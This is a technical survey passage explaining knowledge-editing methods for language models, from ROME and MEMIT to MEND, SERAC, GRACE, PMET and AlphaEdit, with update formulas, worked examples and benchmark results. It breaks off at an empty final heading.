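# Knowledge editing methods that rival or succeed ROME and MEMIT

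## What a knowledge edit must achieve, and how ROME and MEMIT make one

Knowledge editing means changing a trained language model's answer about one particular fact without retraining it. Language models learn facts from their training text, and some of those facts go out of date, but retraining a large model to correct one of them costs far too much. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) points out that fine-tuning the model on the single corrected sentence tends to overfit, so that unrelated answers change too and the correction may not carry over to other wordings. Editing methods try to avoid these problems. The two best known, ROME and MEMIT, both date from 2022 and compute a change to the weights of selected middle layers, an approach called locate-then-edit.

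The running example is the change of British prime minister on 20 July 2026, when Keir Starmer gave his last speech in office (Prime Minister's Office, *Keir Starmer's final speech as Prime Minister*, 2026) and Andy Burnham succeeded him (Scripps News, *Andy Burnham officially takes over as Britain's prime minister*, 2026). A model whose training data ends before that date will still answer "Keir Starmer" when asked who the prime minister is. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) represents an edit as a subject, a relation, and an old object replaced by a new one, which here gives (United Kingdom, prime minister, Keir Starmer → Andy Burnham).

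An edit's scope is the set of inputs whose correct answer changes because of the edit. The model should give the new answer within that scope and behave exactly as before everywhere else. The boundary can be hard to draw. "Who leads the British government?" is in scope, but "Who was prime minister in 2025?" is not, even though it closely resembles the edited question.

### Four criteria

Researchers judge an edit by putting different kinds of question to the edited model and averaging over many edits.

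| Criterion | Example question | Answer wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Who is the prime minister of the UK? | Andy Burnham |
| Generalisation | Who is the UK PM? | Andy Burnham |
| Locality | What team does Messi play for? | Whatever the model answered before |
| Portability | Which country has Andy Burnham as its prime minister? | The United Kingdom |

Reliability is also called efficacy or success rate, and many papers call locality "specificity". Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced portability, the newest of the four, in *Editing Large Language Models* because paraphrases often change only a few words and so reveal little about whether the model has also updated facts that follow from the edit. Their test replaces the subject with an alias ("Britain" for "the UK"), reverses the relation, as in the table, or asks a question that requires one more step of reasoning, such as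 where the prime minister of the UK was born.

Locality scores from different papers need to be compared with care, because papers compute them differently. Yao and colleagues count how often the model's answers to unrelated questions stay the same after the edit, so a harmless edit scores 100%. Other papers count how often the edited model answers unrelated questions correctly. The unedited model may get only 25% of those questions right, in which case the edited model can't be expected to score higher.

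### An MLP layer as a store of keys and values

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to that vector the output of an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. The MLP has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the token's vector into a longer vector k. The second, the output matrix W, turns k into the MLP's output, v = Wk.

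*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced ROME, treats W as a memory. Given a key vector k that encodes a subject, W returns a value vector v that carries properties of that subject. If the columns of a matrix K are many such keys and the columns of V are their values, training has in effect produced a W for which WK ≈ V.

W could return every value exactly if all keys had length one and were at right angles to each other, but real keys overlap. Changing W for the key of "United Kingdom" therefore also changes, to some degree, what W returns for similar keys. Every method that writes to W has to limit this leakage.

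The evidence for this picture comes from an experiment called causal tracing. Meng and colleagues took 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, completed correctly. They added noise to the subject's tokens, which cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, and then restored parts of the original computation to see which ones raised it again. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers raised the probability by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention. Some facts behave differently from the average, such as one about "Mitsubishi Electric", where the decisive token was "Mitsubishi". ROME still reads its key at the subject's last token.

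### ROME: one fact, one layer, an exact constraint

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) edits the matrix W of a single middle layer in three steps.

1. Compute the key. The method runs the model on some 50 short random texts, each followed by the subject "United Kingdom", reads the input to W at the subject's last token, and averages the results into a key k₁.
2. Find the value. Gradient descent searches for a vector v₁ that, when it replaces the MLP's output at that token, makes the model complete "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is" with "Andy Burnham". A penalty holds the model's predictions for "United Kingdom is a" close to what they were, so that the subject keeps its other properties. No weights change in this step.
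3. Write the pair into W. ROME looks for the new matrix W′ that disturbs the old key-value pairs least, in the sense of squared error, while satisfying W′k₁ = v₁ exactly.

The solution to step 3 is a formula:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k₁)ᵀ, where Λ = (v₁ − Wk₁) / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

The numerator of Λ is the gap between the desired value and the value W currently returns. The matrix C = K₀K₀ᵀ summarises the preserved keys K₀, a sample representing the knowledge an edit should leave unchanged. ROME estimates C from Wikipedia text. Multiplying by C⁻¹ shifts the change towards directions that ordinary keys seldom use, which limits the leakage. The added term is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, which is why the method is called Rank-One Model Editing.

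ROME edits one fact at a time, and only in one direction. After the edit above, the model may still fail to complete "The country whose prime minister is Andy Burnham is". Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts and did not intend it for large-scale use.

### MEMIT: many facts, several layers, least squares

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME's successor, MEMIT, the same year. MEMIT writes thousands of facts at once and spreads them over a range of layers, such as layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

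For each fact, MEMIT first uses gradient descent to find a hidden state for the subject's last token at layer 8, the top of the range, that makes the model give the new answer. It then edits the layers in order from 3 to 8. The update to layer 3 is meant to cover one sixth of the distance to that target, the update to layer 4 one fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 covers the rest. MEMIT recomputes the activations after each update because changing a lower layer alters the activations in every layer above it.

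Within a layer, MEMIT gives up ROME's exact constraint. It looks for the change Δ that makes the sum of two squared errors as small as possible:

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

The left-hand term measures the error on the new facts and the right-hand term the error on the old ones. MEMIT assumes that pre-training left W as the best least-squares fit to the old pairs. Setting the derivative to zero then gives Δ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ, and so:

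Δ = R K₁ᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V₁ − WK₁

This notation comes from *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). The MEMIT paper has the same formula with different letters. The symbols mean the following.

- K₁ holds the keys of the facts to edit, one column per fact.
- V₁ holds the values that W should return for those keys.
- R is the gap between the values wanted and the values W returns now. Where the gap is zero, there is nothing to correct.
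- K₀ holds the preserved keys, and V₀ their present values.
- The inverse shrinks the correction in directions where many keys lie, whether old or new.

Nobody can list everything a model has stored, so MEMIT replaces K₀K₀ᵀ with an average over sampled text (100,000 samples for GPT-J) multiplied by a weight λ (15,000 for GPT-J). Only this term protects old knowledge, and it is a soft penalty that discourages damage to old answers but doesn't rule it out. When Meng and colleagues raised λ, locality improved while reliability and generalisation fell, and the combined score peaked at a λ of around 10,000.

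Editing a single fact at a single layer shows how this differs from ROME. Let C be the weighted K₀K₀ᵀ and let a = k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁. Both methods add R(C⁻¹k₁)ᵀ divided by a scalar, which is a for ROME and 1 + a for MEMIT. ROME therefore closes the whole gap, while MEMIT closes a/(1 + a) of it, or four fifths if a is 4, and leaves higher layers to make up some of the shortfall. Meng and colleagues think this is probably why ROME generalised somewhat better than MEMIT when the number of edits was small.

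The original ROME and MEMIT papers both include a K₀ term to protect existing knowledge, but some later accounts omit this penalty. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) prints both update formulas without the term and states that MEMIT's objective contains nothing to protect existing knowledge.

### Batch and sequential editing

In batch editing, all the new facts enter one computation as the columns of K₁ and V₁. The requests must not contradict each other, so a batch cannot include two different prime ministers for the same country.

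In sequential editing, also called lifelong editing, edits arrive one at a time or in small groups, and the model keeps the earlier ones. This is closer to real use, because facts change at different times. A common set-up, which Suresh and Hariharan also use, applies 2,000 edits in twenty rounds of 100. Each round starts from a W that earlier rounds have altered, so errors can accumulate. For this setting, Fang and colleagues add the term KₚKₚᵀ inside the inverse in MEMIT's formula. Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits, so the term gives those edits the same soft protection as the original knowledge.

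Many published scores come from a third setting, in which researchers make one edit, test the model, and undo the edit before making the next. These scores don't measure how edits accumulate, which matters a good deal for ROME. In the MEMIT paper's tests on GPT-J, ROME did well up to 10 successive edits and began to degrade at 32.

### ZsRE, CounterFact and two ways of scoring

Two datasets dominate the field. ZsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) consists of questions with factual answers. Its paraphrases come from translating a question into another language and back. Its locality questions concern unrelated facts, which makes the locality test easy to pass. When Meng and colleagues compared seven editors on GPT-2 XL, all seven scored between 23.2% and 24.9% on locality, against 24.2% for the unedited model, even though some did obvious damage elsewhere.

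Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to be harder. Each of its 21,919 records specifies a false fact to which the model initially assigns a low probability, so an editor gets no credit for answers the model was already likely to give. One record changes the position of the American football player Percy Snow from linebacker to goaltender. Its locality prompts cover other linebackers, whose keys probably lie close to Snow's but whose positions should not change. These prompts expose the damage from plain fine-tuning, which reached 100% reliability with GPT-J on CounterFact but cut locality from 83.0% to 10.3%.

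The datasets also differ in what counts as success. On CounterFact, researchers usually count an edit as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. On ZsRE, they usually require the new answer to be the most probable of all.

Suppose that after the edit a model completes "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is" with these invented probabilities:

| Answer | Probability |
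|---|---|
| Boris Johnson | 40% |
| Andy Burnham | 25% |
| Keir Starmer | 15% |
| All others together | 20% |

The model ranks Burnham above Starmer, so the edit passes the pairwise rule. But the model's top answer is Boris Johnson, so the edit fails the top-answer rule and a user would get a wrong answer.

The pairwise rule also overstates how well a broken model performs, because the model will give the new answer a higher probability than the old one about half the time by chance. After 10,000 successive ROME edits to GPT-J, Meng and colleagues measured reliability, generalisation and locality on CounterFact at 50.2%, 50.4% and 50.2%, all close to chance. On ZsRE, which scores the model's top answer, reliability was 21.0% and locality 0.9%. MEMIT, with 10,000 facts in one batch, scored 98.9%, 88.6% and 73.7% on CounterFact and 96.7% for reliability on ZsRE.

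Neither rule covers the text a model goes on to write. In the same CounterFact test, a fine-tuned GPT-J scored 99.4% on reliability but could no longer produce usable text, so CounterFact results often include a fluency score, which drops when a model repeats itself.

### The methods in order of date

MEND appeared four months before ROME, so it is a rival rather than a successor. Before the first edit, MEND and SERAC need training, which took more than 7 hours for MEND and more than 36 for SERAC in tests by Yao and colleagues. ROME and MEMIT instead need key statistics, which can take hours to days to compute.

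| Method | Date | What it changes | What it needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | October 2021 | Weights of chosen layers, through a trained hypernetwork | Training on example edits |
| ROME | February 2022 | W in one middle layer | Key statistics for that layer |
| SERAC | 2022 | No weights; adds a memory of edits and a second, smaller model | Training of a scope classifier and the second model |
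| MEMIT | October 2022 | W in several middle layers | Key statistics for each layer |
| GRACE | November 2022 | No weights; adds a codebook of edits to one layer | A choice of layer, no training |
| PMET | 2023 | W in several middle layers, with target values that take attention into account | Key statistics for each layer |
| AlphaEdit | October 2024 | W in several middle layers, only in directions that spare the preserved keys | Key statistics and a projection matrix for each layer |

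## Learned editors and external memories: MEND, SERAC and GRACE

ROME and MEMIT calculate a weight change from a formula. MEND instead trains a second network, called a hypernetwork, to produce the change. SERAC and GRACE leave the model's weights unchanged and store the edits in a memory attached to the model.

### MEND: turning a gradient into an edit

Fine-tuning a model on a new answer computes a gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error. It then uses the gradient to adjust the weights so that the new answer becomes more likely. MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition) transforms the gradient for a single example into a weight change that also works for paraphrases and does less damage to the model's other answers.

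The gradient's size makes it difficult for a hypernetwork to process directly. A weight matrix with d rows and d columns has a gradient of d² numbers, or 100 million if d is 10,000. Even a hypernetwork with no hidden layers would need 2d³ weights, or 2 trillion, to turn that gradient into a rank-one edit. Mitchell and colleagues avoid this by using the structure of the gradient.

Let u be the vector that enters the matrix W, and let z = Wu be the output. The weight Wᵢⱼ multiplies uⱼ and affects only zᵢ. If δᵢ is the derivative of the loss L with respect to zᵢ, the chain rule gives:

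∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = δᵢuⱼ, or for the whole matrix, ∇L = δuᵀ

The gradient is therefore a rank-one matrix, like the change that ROME computes. The vectors u and δ fully determine it, so the hypernetwork needs only 2d numbers as input, or 20,000 instead of 100 million. A text of several tokens produces one such matrix per token. MEND transforms each pair of vectors separately and adds up the results, so the final edit can have a rank of 10 or even 100.

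An edit takes a single pass through four steps.

1. Run the model on the prompt "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" with the target answer "Andy Burnham", and save the input u to each matrix that MEND edits.
2. Compute the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the target answer, and backpropagate to get δ for each matrix.
3. Feed u and δ into the hypernetwork, which returns two new vectors, ũ and δ̃, of the same lengths.
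4. Replace W with W − αδ̃ũᵀ, where α is a step size learned for that layer during training.

In GPT models, MEND edits both MLP matrices in each of the last three layers, not the middle ones.

Each step of the hypernetwork's training draws an example edit, a paraphrase of the edited prompt and an unrelated input. It applies the edit to the original model and then measures two losses:

Lₑ = −log p_edited(new answer | paraphrase)

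L_loc = KL(p_original ‖ p_edited), measured on the unrelated input

The KL divergence in the second formula measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when they are identical. Training adjusts the hypernetwork to minimise 0.1Lₑ + L_loc, where lowering Lₑ improves generalisation and lowering L_loc improves locality. The original model's weights stay fixed during this training.

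MEND's hypernetwork starts as the identity function, so training begins from the fine-tuning gradient rather than random noise. MEND also normalises u and δ, rescaling each entry to mean zero and variance one across the training edits, because the raw values can differ by several orders of magnitude. On distilGPT-2 (82 million parameters), edit success dropped from 0.86 to 0.27 without the identity start and to 0.02 without the normalisation.

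Edit success here means average accuracy over the edited prompt and its paraphrases, so it combines reliability and generalisation. Mitchell and colleagues edited how GPT-J continued Wikipedia passages, and MEND reached an edit success of 0.88, against 0.80 for fine-tuning. Perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on unrelated text rose by 0.031 with MEND and by 0.125 with fine-tuning. The "paraphrases" were only the same passages with their beginnings cut off, so they are a weak test of generalisation. On ZsRE questions with the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL, MEND scored 0.89 and fine-tuning 0.87.

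MEND computes a change for each edit in a batch separately and adds the changes together, whereas MEMIT solves for all the new facts jointly. On BART-base (139 million parameters), MEND's edit success on ZsRE fell steadily as the batch grew, even though Mitchell and colleagues trained a separate hypernetwork for each batch size.

| Edits applied at once | Edit success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.97 |
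| 25 | 0.89 |
| 75 | 0.78 |
| 125 | 0.67 |

These figures come from the paper's results table. Its text gives 96% for 25 edits, which doesn't match.

A single edit can also affect answers outside its scope. After Mitchell and colleagues corrected a small T5 model's answer about the president of Mexico, it named the same man as vice president. After an edit stating that Opel makes the Astra, a larger T5 model gave the same answers as before about the Mustang and the Wrangler but attributed the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf to Opel. Mitchell and colleagues blame the training data, which uses random questions as the unrelated inputs, so the hypernetwork is rarely trained on questions that resemble the edit but lie outside its scope.

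### SERAC: a memory, a classifier and a second model

A year later, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), much the same team, argued in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* that the gradient itself was part of the problem. They cited evidence that different inputs may depend on separate parts of a network. If so, the gradient for "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" shows which weights matter for that wording, but it may give little information about a distantly related question whose answer also changes. They did not test this hypothesis directly.

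Their method, SERAC, uses no gradients from the model it edits. It wraps that model, called the base model, in three components.

- The edit memory stores each edit as plain text, for example "Who is the prime minister of the UK? Andy Burnham".
- The scope classifier estimates the probability that a new question falls within the scope of a stored edit.
- The counterfactual model is a small language model that answers a question on the assumption that a given edit is true.

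When a question arrives, the classifier scores it against every edit in the memory. If the highest score is below 0.5, the base model answers. Otherwise the counterfactual model answers, using the question and the best-matching edit. A working classifier would match "Who leads the British government?" to the Burnham edit and leave "What team does Messi play for?" to the base model.

Mitchell and colleagues train SERAC's classifier and counterfactual model separately, on example edits, and neither needs access to the base model's weights. The same pair can therefore serve several base models. Applying edits one by one gives the same result as applying them in a batch, because SERAC only adds each edit to its memory, at about 3 kilobytes per edit.

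One drawback of SERAC is that its in-scope answers come from a counterfactual model that may be much weaker than the base model. In the question-answering tests, the base model was T5-large and the counterfactual model was T5-small. SERAC also retrieves only one edit per question, so it can't combine two edits when an answer depends on both. Its memory grows without limit unless someone periodically trains the contents into the base model.

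Mitchell and colleagues compared SERAC with MEND on four tasks, applying ten edits at once (five for the dialogue task). The hard questions included reversed questions, such as where Boris Johnson is prime minister, and true-or-false questions about the old answer. In the dialogue task, an edit was an instruction such as "Topic: bananas, Sentiment: negative", and the model had to change its opinion to match.

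| Task | Base model | MEND edit success | SERAC edit success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and paraphrases | T5-large | 0.823 | 0.986 |
| Hard questions | T5-large | 0.478 | 0.913 |
| Fact-checking | BERT-base | 0.598 | 0.877 |
| Opinions in dialogue | BlenderBot-90M | 0.494 | 0.991 |

SERAC also changed fewer answers it should have left alone, except in fact-checking. On the hard questions, it changed 2.8% of out-of-scope answers, while MEND changed 25.5%. In fact-checking, the rates were 5.1% for SERAC and 2.1% for MEND, although MEND's edits there worked little better than chance.

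SERAC's errors are easy to trace because a classifier decides whether an edit applies and a separate counterfactual model answers using that edit. On hard in-scope questions, the classifier was right 85.5% of the time, while the counterfactual model, given the right edit, answered 98.7% correctly. Most failures therefore came from the classifier. In fact-checking, the classifier's accuracy fell to 70.6% on claims that resembled an edit but lay outside its scope. Many of these edits depend on numbers, and the default classifier compresses each text into a single vector, in which 105,000 deaths and 111,000 deaths can look almost the same. For fact-checking, Mitchell and colleagues used a slower classifier that reads the edit and the question together. On the hard questions, the slower classifier raised edit success from 0.921 to 0.983 when both classifiers used the same underlying model.

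They also tried leaving out the counterfactual model and putting the retrieved edit into the base model's prompt. Edit success was only 0.487 on the ordinary questions and 0.278 on the hard ones. T5-large often failed to use the correction in its prompt.

### GRACE: a codebook inside one layer

SERAC needs a set of example edits for training. A simpler kind of memory, which doesn't need one, stores the model's hidden state for the edited prompt and returns the new answer whenever a later input produces a hidden state close enough to it. Its weakness is the fixed threshold for "close enough". When Mitchell and colleagues tested such a cache against MEND on ZsRE, the cache performed almost perfectly at the best threshold. Halving the threshold cut edit success to 0.70, and doubling it lowered the model's accuracy on other questions by 22 percentage points.

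GRACE gives every stored edit its own threshold and adjusts that threshold as more edits arrive. In *Aging with GRACE*, Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) designed it for a deployed model whose errors are found one at a time, when the only data to learn from are each error and its correction. GRACE attaches a codebook to one chosen layer, and each entry has three parts.

- The key is the hidden state that entered the layer when the model got the prompt wrong. It is a different vector from the key in ROME.
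- The value is a vector that replaces the layer's output. GRACE finds it with 100 steps of gradient descent, adjusting the vector until the model gives the right answer.
- The radius sets how close a new hidden state must be to the key for the entry to apply.

For each new input, GRACE finds the nearest key. If the distance is smaller than that key's radius, GRACE replaces the layer's output with the stored value. Otherwise, it leaves the output unchanged. In GPT-style models, the replacement affects only the last token of the prompt.

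When a new error needs correcting, GRACE measures the distance from its hidden state to the nearest key and follows one of three rules.

1. Add: if the distance is greater than the existing radius plus the starting radius for new entries, the two regions would not overlap. GRACE creates a new entry with the starting radius.
2. Expand: if the regions would overlap and the existing entry already gives the right answer, GRACE enlarges that entry's radius by the starting radius and adds no key.
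3. Split: if the regions would overlap but the answers differ, GRACE creates a new entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the keys.

Suppose the starting radius is 3.0 and the codebook contains one entry, which answers "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" with "Andy Burnham". Someone then asks "Who was prime minister of the UK in 2025?", and the hidden state lies 2.4 from the stored key. This is inside the radius, so the model wrongly answers "Andy Burnham". Correcting the answer to "Keir Starmer" triggers a split, which gives each key a radius of 1.2 so that the two regions touch without overlapping. Each split like this protects one edit by narrowing the reach of another. Here, a paraphrase of the first question at a distance of 1.5 from its key used to get "Andy Burnham" but no longer does, and it gets "Keir Starmer" if it falls inside the second region.

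Hartvigsen and colleagues first tested GRACE with 1,000 successive ZsRE edits on a T5 model with 60 million parameters. After the edits, the model scored 0.96 on the edited questions and 0.69 on its original question-answering task, down from 0.72 before editing. These are F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping words. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.82 and 0.56. MEND scored 0.27 and 0.25, but it was tested without the large set of training edits it was designed to use.

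GRACE used 137 keys for those 1,000 edits. Each distinct answer requires at least one key, so the edits had at most 137 different answers. A stream of unrelated news would repeat answers far less often.

The second test had almost no repetition. Hartvigsen and colleagues took 238 biographies written by GPT-3 and used the true Wikipedia sentences to correct the false ones in GPT-2 XL. The 1,392 edits needed 1,341 keys, so the codebook grew almost as fast as the list of corrections. The edits worked well. Perplexity on the corrected sentences fell from 132.7 to 7.1, while on general web text it hardly moved, from 15.98 to 15.84. After the same edits with ROME, perplexity was 103.8 on the corrected sentences and 30.3 on web text. In a separate test on T5, answers took 1.32 times as long as before editing, but the delay didn't increase as the codebook grew to about 4,500 entries.

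GRACE's accuracy on paraphrases depends on whether the chosen layer places them near the original prompt. Hartvigsen and colleagues applied 3,000 edits to T5 and tested the model on unseen paraphrases. Scores rose as edits accumulated. A larger starting radius also raised scores but interfered more with unrelated questions. Middle layers did better than early or late ones, and with a small radius, edits in one late layer didn't generalise at all.

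Results were much worse in a later test. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) applied 1,000 successive edits to Llama-3.1-8B and measured accuracy on three datasets, including RIPE, which tests effects on related facts.

| Dataset | Edited prompts, before → after GRACE | Paraphrases, before → after GRACE |
|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 28.45% → 28.51% | 27.00% → 27.05% |
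| CounterFact | 0.81% → 6.50% | 0.50% → 0.50% |
| RIPE | 29.60% → 37.00% | 27.06% → 27.21% |

GRACE barely changed the paraphrase scores, but it also barely changed most of the scores for the edited prompts, and an edit that fails on its own prompt is unlikely to work on a paraphrase. The result may be due as much to how GRACE was set up for this model as to how it handles paraphrases. Locality was 100%, but that is easy to achieve when most edits have no effect.

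Even a successful GRACE edit does not update related knowledge. Hartvigsen and colleagues give the example of changing a model's answer about the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID. The model's answer about the second-to-last pandemic stays the same, although it should now be swine flu.

### Later hypernetworks and memories

MEND trains its hypernetwork only on edits to the original model, not on models that earlier edits have already changed. RLEdit, from 2025, trains on whole sequences of edits. As Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *HiEdit*, it treats the task as reinforcement learning: the hypernetwork proposes a weight change, receives a reward based on the two editing losses, and then makes the next edit to the changed weights. Their method, HiEdit, adds another hypernetwork that picks which layers to change for each fact, about half of those available.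 After 8,000 single ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, reliability was 0% for MEND, 81.4% for RLEdit and 82.1% for HiEdit. The gap between RLEdit (69.1%) and HiEdit (82.1%) was wider on Gemma-2-9B. On CounterFact, which was harder, HiEdit scored 66.5% on Llama-3-8B under the dataset's usual scoring, but only 31.7% when the new answer had to be the model's top choice.

RLEdit and UltraEdit, another editor from 2025, also share a feature that *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls lifelong normalization. Like MEND, these editors rescale u and δ, but they keep updating the means and variances as new edits arrive. UltraEdit needs no hypernetwork. It uses the rescaled vectors in a least-squares problem that penalizes large weight changes and has an exact solution. Ma and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, combining lifelong normalization with this penalized least-squares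 method bounds the size of each change and makes the changes for unrelated facts nearly perpendicular, so that they interfere little with one another. The main assumption is that the distribution of gradients shifts less and less as editing continues.

They also found that edits worked better when others had come before them, presumably because the running statistics had become more accurate. Their own editor, StableEdit, therefore starts with warm-up edits. It also accounts for correlations between the entries of δ. The table shows reliability after 20,000 ZsRE edits made in groups of 100.

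| Editor | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5% | 36.8% | 27.2% |
| MEND | 3.3% | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| RLEdit | 71.6% | 91.1% | 72.7% |
| UltraEdit | 85.3% | 90.1% | 78.0% |
| StableEdit | 87.4% | 90.6% | 82.1% |

After 500,000 edits from another dataset, WikiBigEdit, UltraEdit still had 69.0% reliability on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and StableEdit had 72.4%. When Ma and colleagues removed the normalization from StableEdit in a shorter run on Mistral-7B, reliability fell from 78.9% to 39.1%. The unedited model also scored 39.1%, so the edits had stopped having any effect, although Ma and colleagues describe the result as a collapse.

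LightEdit, a memory method by Jung and colleagues, keeps SERAC's text memory and classifier but drops the counterfactual model. It puts the relevant edits into the base model's prompt, an approach that had failed with T5-large, and lowers the probability of the first token of the old answer. After 1,000 successive edits to Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 95.4% for reliability, 94.8% for generalisation and 99.7% for locality on ZsRE. On CounterFact, generalisation was lower, at 81.4%. Like SERAC, LightEdit relies heavily on recognising when an edit applies. Without the classifier, its locality on ZsRE fell to 46.1%.

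## Constraining the weight update: PMET and AlphaEdit

PMET and AlphaEdit go back to writing facts into W, the MLP's output matrix, and keep most of MEMIT's procedure. PMET finds the target values V₁ differently. AlphaEdit restricts the directions in which W may change, aiming to replace MEMIT's soft penalty with a guarantee that old answers stay the same.

### PMET: a target value for the MLP alone

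To find the target for an edit, MEMIT adjusts the hidden state output by the top edited layer until the model gives the new answer. That hidden state includes the outputs of both attention and the MLP, but MEMIT writes the whole adjustment into MLP weights. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *PMET* that this makes the edit imprecise, because the target includes information that the MLP doesn't need.

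PMET adjusts attention as well as the MLP output, but it adjusts attention only while searching for the target. It includes attention because, when Li and colleagues adjusted the MLP output alone, the optimisation sometimes got stuck before the model gave the new answer.

1. At the subject's last token in the top edited layer, add an adjustable vector δᵃ to the attention output and another, δᵐ, to the MLP output m.
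2. Run gradient descent on both until the new answer becomes likely after a range of prefixes. A KL penalty keeps the model's other predictions about the subject close to what they were.
3. Discard δᵃ, and use m + δᵐ as the target value in MEMIT's formula.

Li and colleagues justify discarding δᵃ with an experiment on GPT-J. They ran 1,209 factual statements through the model and compared the last token's hidden state before and after each module. Beyond layer 15, the MLP states gradually settled in one direction, while the attention states kept changing. Li and colleagues conclude that attention mostly holds general routines for extracting knowledge, which can stay the same when a fact changes. This evidence is indirect, since similarity between vectors doesn't show where a model stores a fact. Discarding δᵃ may also leave the edit too weak, because gradient descent finds δᵐ with δᵃ in place.

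PMET's measured gains are small. Li and colleagues report that average reliability, in which they include paraphrases, was 3.3% higher than the best earlier method's on CounterFact and 0.4% higher on ZsRE. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) compared PMET with MEMIT on three models, making CounterFact edits one at a time. After 300 edits, PMET's generalisation was 1.5 to 2 points higher on each model. After 5,000, its reliability was higher on GPT-J (85.0% against 74.5%) but lower on Llama-3-8B (82.0% against 87.1%) and Qwen3-4B (82.0% against 85.3%).

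### AlphaEdit: using only the free directions

A change Δ does not alter the preserved values if ΔK₀ = 0, because then (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀ = V₀. This condition holds when every row of Δ is orthogonal to every preserved key. AlphaEdit confines its changes to the directions that are orthogonal to these keys, which form the null space.

K₀ has 100,000 columns, so Fang and colleagues work with the smaller matrix K₀K₀ᵀ, which has the same null space. They build a projection matrix P in three steps.

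1. Compute the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of K₀K₀ᵀ. Each eigenvalue measures how heavily the preserved keys use the direction of its eigenvector.
2. Keep the eigenvectors whose eigenvalue is zero, as the columns of a matrix Û.
3. Set P = ÛÛᵀ.

Multiplying a change Δ by P removes its components in the span of the preserved keys K₀, so ΔPK₀ = 0. P doesn't depend on the facts being edited, so it can be computed once and reused for all later edits.

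With P in place, AlphaEdit drops MEMIT's K₀ penalty and makes this sum as small as possible:

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

The first term is the error on the new facts and the second penalises large changes. The third protects earlier edits. AlphaEdit assumes that W already returns the right values for their keys, Kₚ, so ΔPKₚ is the disturbance the new edit would cause. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

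(ΔPK₁ − R)K₁ᵀP + ΔP + ΔPKₚKₚᵀP = 0

Collecting the terms that contain ΔP then gives the change that AlphaEdit adds to W:

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP (KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

This is the sequential form of MEMIT's formula with P inserted and the identity matrix I in place of K₀K₀ᵀ. It protects the original knowledge with the projection but still protects earlier edits with only a soft penalty.

### A worked example

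Let W be the single row [2, 1], which maps a two-entry key to one number. W maps the preserved key (1, 0) to 2. It also maps the new key (0.6, 0.8) to 2, and the edit should raise that output to 4.

Here K₀K₀ᵀ has eigenvalue 1 along the first axis and 0 along the second, so P sets the first entry of any update to zero and leaves the second unchanged.

| Update to W | Output for the new key (target 4) | Output for the preserved key (should stay 2) |
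|---|---|---|
| Smallest unconstrained: [1.2, 1.6] | 4 | 3.2 |
| Projected: [0, 2.5] | 4 | 2 |
| Projected, with the size penalty: [0, 0.976] | 2.78 | 2 |

The unconstrained update reaches the target output but damages the preserved output. The projected update avoids this damage but must be larger, because it can use only one of the new key's two entries. The formula above penalizes the update's size, so here the projected update closes only 39% of the gap to the target. As in MEMIT, later layers can make up some of the shortfall.

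Suppose the layer must also preserve a second key, (0, 0.05), which returns 0.05. The two preserved keys span the plane, so the exact null space contains only zero and no edit is possible. Real layers have the same problem, because K₀K₀ᵀ rarely has eigenvalues of exactly zero. Fang and colleagues therefore treat any eigenvalue below 0.01 as zero. The second key's eigenvalue is 0.05², or 0.0025, so the edit can still change the weights along that key's direction. The update [0, 2.5] then moves the key's output from 0.05 to 0.175, three and a half times its old value.

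The guarantee is therefore approximate, and it covers only the sampled keys. A fact outside the sample is protected only to the extent that its key lies in the same directions as the sampled keys.

Two later methods change the constraint. *LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, 2026) projects onto the null space of the weights instead, so it doesn't need the sample of preserved keys, which takes one A100 GPU roughly 56 hours to process for Llama-3-8B. *AlphaEdit+* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the projection when new facts conflict with preserved ones, assigns weights to the protection of earlier edits and smooths inconsistent target values.

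### The original test and its reproduction

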